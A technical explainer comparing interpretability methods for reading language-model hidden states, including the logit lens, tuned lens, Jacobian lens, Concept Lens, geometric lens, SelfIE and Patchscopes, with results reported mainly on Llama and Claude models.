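The vocabulary readout can work in an untied model, where the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix are separate, as results on Llama-2 7B show. Rimsky used the unembedding matrix to read "Berlin" from the model's hidden states several layers before the end, and Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings to recover whole words from their pieces. The logit lens doesn't use the input embeddings, so the two matrices don't need to match, but reading an untied model does require choosing between them.

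How much that choice matters depends on how different the tables are. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. For each pair of tables, they measured the average cosine between the same token's two vectors, then repeated this after fitting the best rotation and the best linear map from one table to the other. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

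| Tables compared | No map | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The 0.012 figure matters most for the lens because it compares the input and output tables of one model, which act on the same residual stream. It means that a token's input vector is almost perpendicular to its output vector. Pythia-2.8B, which is also untied, gave −0.001. The other two figures without a map compare separately trained models, whose coordinates would not be expected to match.

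If a Llama model's input embeddings and unembedding matrix differ that much, the unembedding matrix won't identify the current token in the earliest layers, where the hidden state is still close to an input embedding. This is how Elhoushi and colleagues explain the apparently irrelevant early readouts of LLaMA 7B. The input embeddings are better for finding which word an early state represents, while the unembedding matrix is better for finding what the model would predict from it. There's no fixed layer at which to switch between them. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the input embeddings still worked halfway through Llama-2 7B.

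Tying the tables doesn't solve the problem, because the tied table resembles the untied output table more than the untied input one (see the table above). Lopardo and colleagues trace this to early training, when the tied table gets much stronger gradients from the output side. Strengthening the input-side gradients reduced the effect, which is good evidence for their explanation. So a tied model starts its computation from vectors that training has shaped mainly for prediction.

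Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers were harder to read as predictions in the tied version of OLMo-1B than in the untied one. They trained a map for each layer and measured the gap in bits between the resulting prediction and the model's final one, where zero means a perfect match. Before the first layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 in the untied one, and it stayed larger in the tied version through the early layers. The two versions also used different editions of the training data, so tying may not account for all of the difference. In Elhoushi and colleagues' test, the only tied Llama had the highest middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia, although it was also the smallest model.

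### Directions that the output step barely reads

In the four-coordinate example, the fourth coordinate has no effect on the ranking of the words, but its value could still determine whether a later block writes "Paris". A real model can use any direction nearly perpendicular to the token rows in a similar way.

To find such directions, we can multiply a direction of length one by the unembedding matrix. This gives a vector of changes to the logits, and the length of that vector measures how strongly the output step reads the direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds a full set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the most strongly read to the least. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark", which in Llama-2 13B is 256 of 5,120 directions.

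Cancedda suspected that a model might use these directions to keep track of facts about the whole text without affecting its prediction of the next word. Some blocks do write to them, especially the feed-forward block of layer 3 in Llama-2 13B (counting from 0). To test whether this matters, Cancedda removed the weakly read part of the hidden states after a given layer and measured how well the model predicted 13,268 tokens of English web text. Removing it after layer 3 worsened predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. When Cancedda removed only the part that both vocabulary tables read weakly, the model wrote "1969" repeatedly in one sample.

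However, most of the damage came from a single token position. The layer 3 block writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely along the weakly read directions, and attention heads use that token as an attention sink. Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the weakly read parts between texts instead of removing them. Each text begins with the same special token, so the swap left the first position unchanged and scrambled all the others. The large loss from disturbing the weakest 5% disappeared, but it came back when Cancedda removed those directions only at the first token.

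At other positions, the weakest 5% seems to hold little that Llama-2 13B needs to predict ordinary English text. But the sample was small, and an average over thousands of tokens could hide a signal that matters in only a few. Tokens that many later positions attend to also have unusually strong components along these directions from about layer 13 on. These tokens' states don't resemble the first token's, and Cancedda doesn't settle whether they are also attention sinks. The experiments covered only base models from the Llama 2 family.

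The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, so Cancedda also ran a test that kept the weakest 5% of directions, to protect the attention sink, and removed the next-weakest 25% after layer 12. The average loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 24%. The model still wrote coherent text when Cancedda removed a somewhat smaller share. These directions contribute something, but much less than their number suggests.

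A direction can also be easy to read but uninformative. The direction that Llama-2's unembedding matrix responds to most strongly largely tracks how common a token is, so a hidden state with a large component along it will favour common or rare tokens, whatever the text is about. McCormick found a similar problem in GPT-2, where the closest matches to a vector were often all very frequent or all very rare tokens. He hid most of these lists, but acknowledged that some of the hidden words were probably meaningful.

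### What survives the projection

The full list of logits can contain nearly all the information in a hidden state. Llama-2 7B computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 coordinates, so if every direction in the rescaled state affects the logits at least slightly, one could recover that state from them. Only the hidden state's original length would be missing. Most of the information loss comes from keeping only the top few tokens.

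Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this loss in three models that accept images, including Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. They showed the models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue cylinder, to be answered in one word. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from the model's hidden states or from various sets of scores. These are the results for Llama when the object was present:

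| Input to the probe | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's material | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 78% | 100% | 78% | 0.73 |
| "Yes" and "No" scores at every layer | 66% | 100% | 66% | 1.32 |
| Final scores of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 37% | 51% | 1.78 |
| Final scores of about 80 tokens | 75% | 98% | 65% | 1.18 |
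| Final scores of about 600 tokens | 78% | 100% | 76% | 0.88 |

The scores at every layer come from a tuned lens, whose trained maps favour information that helps predict the final answer. Even so, the "Yes" and "No" scores together revealed a good deal about the object and something about the rest of the picture. At the last layer, those two scores alone revealed almost nothing about the object, but about 80 scores revealed its colour and shape nearly as well as the full hidden state did. The probes could also recover properties of the object that the question hadn't mentioned.

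Someone looking at the top of the list would see only "Yes" and "No". The colour is encoded in small differences between the scores of other tokens, and it takes a trained probe to find the pattern. So a word's absence from the top of a lens's output is weak evidence that the information is missing from the hidden state. The probes show that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. The experiment also used pictures and one-word answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to a Llama model reading ordinary text.

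### Concepts without a token of their own

Even if every other condition holds, a vocabulary readout can only show individual tokens. If Llama-2 7B is about to write "northeastern", the correct first token is "n", which also starts many other words. Llama 3 groups digits in threes, so a correct prediction of any year from 2020 to 2029 would appear as "202". Names and technical terms often need several tokens, even in Llama 3's larger vocabulary. Researchers have extended the readout to multi-token phrases, but this requires extra training or computation.

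Tokens with several meanings cause the opposite problem. "Bank" has the same row whether the text is about rivers or money, so its score can't show which meaning the hidden state represents. The neighbouring words on the list can help if they include "loan" or "shore", but then the researcher is interpreting a group of words instead of reading a single label.

Other things a model must track have no obvious word. When a Llama model writes code, for example, it has to represent how many brackets are still open. McCormick found a possible case in GPT-2 small. One attention head produced a vector for "baseball" whose closest words looked like nonsense, yet later tokens attended to it in a way that seemed to make sense. He suggests that the vector matches some feature of those tokens that isn't about word meaning. He observed this in one sentence and didn't test it by changing the vector.

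Oskin's small models give a rough idea of how common concepts without names might be. In these models, 78% of the feed-forward units were clear detectors, but only 38.7% had an output that the logit lens could match to a recognisable category of words. The share with a name is probably higher, because Oskin checked only seven categories and the plain lens does badly in the middle layers. Oskin found that the concepts without names tended to be abstract and spread over many units, while features of particular tokens often had their own unit.

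The best tests of vocabulary readouts leave these cases out, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the readout. Kaplan and colleagues could check their readout of Llama-2 7B against the original word only because they started with single-token words. Their success rate of more than 80% therefore applies to concepts that have their own token, and doesn't show how often the readout would work for an unclosed bracket.

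## How the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct for differences between layers

If the middle layers store information along different directions from the last layer, a lens can first map the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates. The tuned lens uses a map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes the map from derivatives. The choice between the two lenses matters most for intermediate results such as "France", which a model may need in order to produce "Paris" but never outputs.

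### Training a map for each layer

For each layer l, Belrose and colleagues add a matrix A(l) and a fixed vector b(l) to the logit lens:

tuned(h) = softmax(U · RMSNorm(A(l)·h + b(l)))

Here U is the unembedding matrix. A(l) can rotate, stretch and mix directions, and b(l) accounts for what the later layers add on average. In Llama-2 7B, A(l) would have about 17 million numbers. A separate unembedding matrix for the layer would need 131 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse.

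The model itself stays frozen during training. At each position in the training text, the loss compares the lens's probabilities q with the model's final probabilities p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) · log₂(p(t)/q(t))

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two predictions match. If the model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and the lens gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Training needs no labeled data because the target is the model's own output. Each map starts as the identity, so it initially matches the logit lens, and trains on about 65 million tokens. Training a full set of maps for one model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

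The 2023 study covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, BLOOM and OPT, and the logit lens worked badly on several of them. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current token. It also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own in most layers, whereas the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better in every model family.

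The only Llama model in the study was the original LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on it and applied that lens to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's predictions about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, its error was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. A tuned lens for a base Llama model is therefore probably usable on its chat version too.

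### How a tuned lens skips to the answer

In the earlier four-coordinate example, the logit lens read the middle state (1, 3, 1, 0) as "France", and later layers then added (5, −1, 0, 0), which made "Paris" the answer. Suppose the later layers added the same vector to every state. Training would then set A to the identity and b to (5, −1, 0, 0). The resulting lens would reproduce the final prediction exactly, so its loss would be zero. But at the middle layer, it would give "Paris" 89% and "France" 7% before the model had produced "Paris".

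Real layers don't add the same vector every time, and a linear map can't copy everything they do, but it can learn shortcuts. If hidden states that contain both "France" and "capital" usually come before "Paris" in the training text, A(l) can learn to turn that combination into "Paris". Belrose and colleagues point out that training on the model's own predictions doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks. The lens can still show a result several layers before the model computes it.

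Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found this happening in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They tested a prompt for which the model has to think of Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared in some layers but ranked lower. In the first third of the model, the matrix was practically the identity, and the lens's better predictions came almost entirely from b(l), which is the same for every input.

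Because a tuned lens is trained, its results on Llama, including those on the language of the middle layers, may partly reflect what the lens has learned. In Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues saw the valid answers to a multiple-choice question rise to the top of the lens's predictions well before the model chose among them. A tuned lens could learn to produce that early rise just from signs that the text is a multiple-choice question.

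Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on directions the model also uses. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens's output, then replaced the hidden state's component along each one with its average value. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This doesn't show that the lens attaches the right word to a direction, because the model may use a direction to represent "France" while the lens translates it as "Paris".

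### Computing the map from derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives for a function with several inputs and outputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (x·y, x + y) has a Jacobian with rows (3, 2) and (1, 1) at the point (2, 3). If x and y both rise by 0.1, the first row gives an estimated increase in x·y of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, close to the true increase of 0.51. The Jacobian depends on where we compute it. At (5, 1), its first row is (1, 5).

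For the J-lens, the function is everything the model does after layer l. The inputs are the coordinates of the hidden state at position t, and the outputs are the coordinates of the final hidden state at t or at a later position t′. Later positions count too, since a change at "France" can affect the final state at "is". The lens uses the average of these Jacobians:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

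J-lens(h) = softmax(U · RMSNorm(J(l)·h))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, from text similar to a model's training data. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer at once. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, each Jacobian has 4,096 rows, so 1,000 passages require about four million backward passes, although software can run many of them together. In most of their experiments, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last one, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

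The logit lens is the J-lens with J(l) set to the identity matrix, so it treats a change in the middle of the model as if it reached the end unaltered. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no fixed vector b(l), so it does not correct for a constant shift. If the later layers only add (5, −1, 0, 0) to every state, the derivative of that addition is zero, so J(l) is the identity and the readout of (1, 3, 1, 0) is still "France".

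A Jacobian computed from a single prompt could still skip ahead to the model's answer. On "The capital of France is", the later layers may turn the "France" direction into "Paris", and the prompt's Jacobian would include this step. But most texts that mention France don't ask for its capital, so over a thousand unrelated passages, the direction's more consistent effect should be to make the word "France" more likely at some point. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians to separate what a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses that state in the current prompt.

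### An example with swapped coordinates

The output step in our example reads "Paris" from the first coordinate and "France" from the second. Suppose the middle layers store these two the other way round, and the later layers always swap them back. The average Jacobian is then the matrix that swaps the first two coordinates, and the J-lens applies it before the output step. For the middle state (3, 1, 1, 0), the two lenses give:

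| Lens | Vector passed to the output step | Paris | France | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 84.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| J-lens | (1, 3, 1, 0) | 7.6% | 84.8% | 7.6% |

The J-lens is exactly right here because the later layers apply the same linear map on every prompt. If they instead swapped the first two coordinates on 90% of prompts and left them unchanged on the other 10%, the average Jacobian would turn (3, 1, 1, 0) into (1.2, 2.8, 1, 0), and the J-lens would give "France" 80.5%. It would give the same answer on the prompts without a swap, where the model itself would output "Paris".

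### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, covering questions that take several steps, word associations, text in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each intermediate step was a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. For each lens, they recorded how often this token was among the top k at any layer, then combined the results for many values of k into one score.

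The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step questions and associations and larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for rhymes and associations. In those two sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a line break or a full stop, where a prediction of the next token reveals little about the intermediate.

When the test was how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the order was reversed. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. That is reasonable if the goal is to find intermediate steps, but it also means that a J-lens readout isn't an early version of the model's answer. (They also report that changing a hidden state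 along J-lens directions altered Claude's answers more often than doing so along the other lenses' directions.)

The J-lens's designers also designed these tests, and all the results come from Claude models. But the J-lens doesn't seem to depend much on the details of the fitting. It did better than the other two lenses even with only 10 passages in the average, and freezing the attention weights while computing the derivatives made little difference to how well it found intermediates.

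*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports a small independent check on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked above it. This order fits the two steps of the question, but the check used only one prompt.

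### What the J-lens shows at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens readouts of Claude are mostly noise up to about 38% of the model's depth. From there to about 92%, they often name things the model is working on. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token.

In one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

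The boundaries come from several measurements. The lens almost never predicts the next token correctly in the early layers, and its accuracy jumps in the last few. In the middle band, the same word often stays at the top across several neighbouring positions, which suggests that it describes the topic and not just the current token. The vocabulary directions are also arranged similarly from layer to layer within each band. However, the researchers examined only 25 evenly spaced layers, which they acknowledge makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

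All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the noise in the first third could come from the lens rather than the model. The lens's linear approximation has to cover the most computation in the early layers because they are furthest from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they ended the prompt with a blend of two countries' input embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the depth onward, it switched abruptly. This shows that something changes in Claude at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain something worth reading.

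In a 32-layer Llama, the same proportions would put the readable band at roughly layers 12 to 29. This range is only a starting guess, because Ni and Zou's first rule for picking layers didn't carry over from Qwen to Llama. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses a layer chosen in advance, two-thirds of the way through the model.

### How much of a hidden state the words cover

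Each token has its own J-lens direction, the matching row of U·J(l). Llama 3.1 8B would have about 31 such directions for every coordinate of the hidden state, so a researcher could probably reproduce any hidden state, even one unrelated to words, by combining enough of them.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, all with positive weights. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. For each hidden state in Claude, they kept adding directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at around 25 directions. Together, these explained at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

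*J-Space* warns that accounting for 10% of the variance doesn't mean the readable part occupies 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information. Variance depends on squared length. If a hidden state is 3v + 9w, with v and w perpendicular and of length one, v accounts for 9/(9 + 81), or 10%, of the squared length, but v could still determine the answer. The figure does mean that most of the residual stream's contents won't appear in a J-lens readout. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and other bookkeeping.

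After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Later in the list, the lens showed nearly all the animals in the category, including ones Claude hadn't read yet. These words seem to represent the shared category, so the appearance of "whale" doesn't mean that the model is representing a whale in particular. The readout also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a single fact or to three separate ones.

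### Reading phrases in Llama models

The most detailed measurements on Llama come from research on concepts that take more than one token. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because the average ignores word order.

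Ni and Zou worked around this by searching for the first token of each main word in a name. This can test for a name chosen in advance, but it can't distinguish two phrases that start with the same token.

Concept Lens, proposed by Gong and colleagues, looks for whole phrases in two stages. First, it takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens and prompts the model to complete each one into a concept, given the original prompt, so "black" might become "black hole". Next, it inserts each candidate into a fixed text that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the neutral sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It averages the hidden states at selected positions in that sentence, after subtracting what is normally there, to get a vector for the phrase. The candidate's score depends on how closely this vector matches the original hidden state after both pass through the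 J-lens.

To test the second stage, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector from the split word was closest to the J-lens direction of the whole word 99.0% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.8% in Llama-3.3-70B. When they used the average of the two fragments' directions instead, the figures were 66.0% and 52.4%.

The main test used 2,400 prompts, each hinting at an unstated concept several tokens long. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept among its top ten entries at any layer in the middle band. Besides the J-lens, Gong and colleagues tested the R-lens, a variant from Blank and colleagues that changes the backward pass to limit the build-up of errors. They also tested the template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had developed for phrases. For each word or phrase on a list, the template lens averages the hidden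 states at the ends of many passages where that phrase would come next, and adjusts for what all the passages share.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | With the concept supplied | Llama-3.3-70B | With the concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 44.3% | 91.9% | 46.5% | 83.3% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.9% | 95.9% | 61.8% | 81.8% |
| Template lens | 19.9% | 67.5% | 23.5% | 80.8% |

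All the methods did much better when the right concept was added to the candidates, so most failures come from the concept being missing. The template lens scored low in the full test because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the right answers. On the 70B model, the three methods are nearly equal once the right concept is included.

The R-lens is clearly better than the J-lens in the full test on both Llama models, which fits the claim that it gives cleaner readouts in early layers. But Gong and colleagues note that the model may not represent the concept a prompt hints at. For example, it may sometimes reach "event horizon" without first representing "black hole". A failure can therefore mean either that the lens missed the concept or that the model never represented it.

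Concept Lens also includes the original prompt when the model proposes candidates, so the model could produce a plausible phrase from the text alone. To check for this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidate list the same and replaced only the hidden state with one from a similar prompt about something else. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept. Swapping concept vectors inside the model also changed some answers in the expected direction.

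Two puzzles both led Llama-3.1-8B to answer "Noor is the youngest", but their readouts at layer 17 differed. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the puzzle that contradicted itself and "youngest person" for the consistent version. In another pair, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such a readout would detect a contradiction or a joke.

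Concept Lens takes little compute to set up for anyone who already has a J-lens. On Qwen3.6-27B, setup took a tenth of an hour on one A100 GPU. Gong and colleagues estimate that the oracle lens, another extension from Gurnee and colleagues that trains extra models to write and reconstruct phrases, would need 2,000 to 4,000 GPU hours for a single layer. The template lens needs less compute than the oracle lens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early, because it learns from contexts in which a word comes next.

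### Problems with averaging

A Jacobian describes small changes around one state. The J-lens averages Jacobians from many states and applies the average to a whole hidden state. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians used to compute it.

For example, suppose the later layers rotate a pair of coordinates by 60 degrees clockwise on half of all prompts and by 60 degrees anticlockwise on the other half. The average of the two rotations halves both coordinates without rotating them. If the hidden state has no other components, RMSNorm undoes the halving, so the J-lens gives the same readout as the logit lens and is off by 60 degrees on every prompt.

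*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains when averaging the Jacobian makes sense. Suppose we plot an output against the hidden state and fit the best straight line. The slope at any one point may be very different from the slope of the line, but if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average of all the slopes equals the slope of the line, by a result in statistics called Stein's lemma. The average Jacobian is then the slope of the best linear prediction of the final state. This holds less well the further the hidden states are from Gaussian and the more nonlinear the model's later layers are.

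Llama's hidden states are far from Gaussian at some positions, such as the first token in Llama-2 7B, which has massive activations. Gurnee and colleagues considered leaving out the first few tokens and any positions with unusually long vectors. Leaving out the first tokens made no meaningful difference in Claude, but the same may not be true of Llama.

The Gaussian result also complicates Gurnee and colleagues' description of the tuned lens as capturing correlations and the J-lens as capturing causes. If hidden states were Gaussian, an average of causal effects would equal a slope fitted to correlations. Some of the J-lens's advantage may therefore come from other differences, such as that it includes effects on later positions and omits the fixed vector b(l).

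Researchers are trying other ways to estimate the matrix, including the R-lens and Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the J++-lens keeps one matrix per layer and changes only how it is estimated. A better estimate could reduce errors, but a single matrix per layer still can't capture how later layers treat the same direction differently on different prompts.

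### An exact linear map for one prompt

A researcher who cares about only one prompt doesn't need an average. Gurnee and colleagues describe recent work that represents a model's entire computation on a given prompt as a linear map, called a detached Jacobian. The map reproduces the output exactly, and the method computes it by treating certain quantities as constants when taking derivatives.

Llama's equations are well suited to this because its blocks add no fixed vectors. Three things in them are not linear: the attention weights, the division by the root mean square, and the gates in the feed-forward blocks. Once the prompt has run, each of these has a known value. If we hold those values fixed, every remaining step is a multiplication by a matrix or an addition, and the final hidden state at position t is

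h(final, t) = M(t, 1)·e(1) + M(t, 2)·e(2) + … + M(t, t)·e(t)

where e(s) is the input embedding of token s and M(t, s) is a matrix that depends on the prompt. For "The capital of France is", there are five terms, and each contributes a definite amount to the final "Paris" score. The same approach works from any middle layer.

This detached map is good for dividing up an output that the model has already produced, but it can be wrong about what would happen if something changed. Take the product x·y at (2, 3), which is 6. If x is the gate and we fix it at 2, the map is 2·y, which gives exactly 6, while the ordinary Jacobian row (3, 2), applied to (2, 3), gives 12. But if x rises to 2.1, the true product rises to 6.3. The Jacobian correctly predicts this increase of 0.3, while the map with the fixed gate still gives 6.

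A map computed for a single prompt is also less suitable for finding intermediate steps. The map for "The capital of France is" includes whatever turned "France" into "Paris" on that prompt, which averaging over prompts is meant to remove. Changing one word in the prompt requires computing the whole map again.

### Regions instead of directions

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) proposes the geometric lens, which needs no training or averaging. The lens treats a concept as a region of hidden-state space rather than a direction.

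At the last layer, the region for "Paris" contains every rescaled final state z for which "Paris" has the highest logit. Ma and Wolfinger show that these regions form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, in which each token has a centre and a weight. In a model like Llama, the centre is half of the token's unembedding row u, and the weight is a quarter of the row's squared length. A state belongs to the token with the smallest value of

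|z − u/2|² − |u|²/4 = |z|² − u·z

The first term on the right is the same for every token, so the token with the largest logit always has the smallest value. In the four-coordinate example, the final state gives 0.25 for "Paris" and 2.75 for "France". At this layer, the regions contain the same information as the ranking of tokens, but the centres and weights can also help show how tokens are related. In Microsoft's Phi-2 model, for instance, Ma and Wolfinger used the weights to separate narrower terms for "Dogs" from broader ones, which distance alone couldn't do.

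To read the middle layers, Ma and Wolfinger divide each layer's computation into pieces that are each linear. A hidden state follows a fixed path through these pieces until attention brings in information from another token and moves it onto a different path. The lens assigns the hidden state to a token's region at each layer. They report that the lens can recover the correct fact when the prompt contains misleading information.

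The geometric lens still labels each region with a single token, so it doesn't solve the "black hole" problem. If it labels a middle state by the region its path leads to, it could also skip from "France" to "Paris", as the tuned lens does. It is also harder to apply to Llama, whose gating function is smooth, so the feed-forward blocks don't divide into linear pieces unless we approximate the gates or hold them fixed for each input.

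## Having a model describe its hidden states in sentences

Concept Lens can find "black hole" where a token list shows only "black", but expressing a relation such as "spiders have eight legs" takes a sentence. A language model already turns hidden states into sentences whenever it writes, so researchers have tried inserting a hidden state into a new prompt and having the model's own layers describe it. In a simple version of this, Kaplan and colleagues inserted single vectors into a prompt and had Llama-2 7B repeat the word.

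### SelfIE

A chat model can summarise a message in its prompt. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) replaces the message with a hidden state.

Suppose a researcher wants a description of the hidden state at "France" after layer 30 of Llama-2-70B-Chat, the 80-layer model used in most of the SelfIE experiments. She runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and saves that vector. Then she writes a second prompt, in which the user's message is a placeholder repeated five times and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". When the second run reaches layer 3, she replaces the hidden states at all five placeholders with the saved vector, which is the only thing from the first prompt that enters the second run. The model continues the reply one token at a time, and she repeats the replacement for each new token.

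The model tends to keep writing after it has described the vector. Chen and colleagues give the example of the output "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector might stand only for the mountain, with the rest a likely continuation. To separate the two, they compute a relevancy score for each token:

relevancy(i) = P(token i | earlier tokens, vector inserted) − P(token i | earlier tokens, placeholder left alone)

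Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.80 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is then 0.79. The preceding words "popular tourist" make "attraction" likely even without the vector, so its probability might be 0.90 with the vector and 0.88 without it, for a score of 0.02. A low score doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information, because "attraction" would score low here even if the vector did represent tourism.

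To measure the descriptions' accuracy, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each passage described a series of actions that left an object in one of two states. They took the hidden state at the object's last mention and had the model choose between the object's true state and the false one. On 3,400 passages, the model chose correctly about 60–80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Hidden states from later layers gave better results. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well as SelfIE, which needed no training.

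They also present descriptions of single prompts. For a physics question about syrup, early layers gave "glittery", later ones gave thickness, and still later ones gave the term "viscosity". The order is plausible, but these examples were selected and have no known right answer.

An editing experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions matter for behaviour. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to rank humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then changed the weights of layer 6 to move the layer's output towards a vector that SelfIE had described in terms of equality. Afterwards the model treated humans and aliens as equal in 96 of the 100 scenarios, compared with one when they used randomly chosen vectors. SelfIE had identified a vector with the intended effect, but this doesn't confirm the details of its descriptions.

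### When a vector works at another layer

In the France example, the vector comes from layer 30 but enters the new run at layer 3, where the model normally has vectors much closer to input embeddings. Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because all layers add to the same residual stream, which gives different depths a common representation. The logit lens gives poor results halfway through some Llama models, which shows that the match is far from complete. But insertion only requires that some later block in the new run can use the vector, while the logit lens requires the vector to line up with the unembedding rows.

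The vector's length probably helps too. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a vector from layer 30 is long compared with what the first few layers add to it. Its direction may therefore change little before it reaches the layers that normally process such vectors.

Insertion fails if the vector enters at too late a layer, because attention has to carry its information from the placeholders to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its reply. If the vector enters at layer 70 of 80, few attention blocks remain to do this. In the TextWorld test, inserting before layer 20 generally gave the best results.

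The model also has to follow the instruction. On the same test, Llama-2-Chat 7B named neither of the two options in 27% of its replies, compared with 18% for the 13B version and 4% for the 70B version. When the models did choose an option, their accuracy was similar at all three sizes. A poor description from a small Llama may therefore reflect the model's ability to follow instructions more than the content of the hidden state.

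### Patchscopes and the logit lens as a special case

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned this idea into a general framework. Four settings specify where the vector comes from: the source prompt, token position, model and layer. Five more specify what happens to it: a target prompt, position, model and layer, and a map that the researcher can apply to the vector on the way. Several methods differ only in these five:

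| Setting | Logit lens | Tuned lens | SelfIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | Same as source | Same as source | Request for a summary |
| Target position | Same as source | Same as source | Placeholders |
| Target model | Same as source | Same as source | Same as source |
| Target layer | Last | Last | 3 |
| Map | None | Trained matrix and offset | None |

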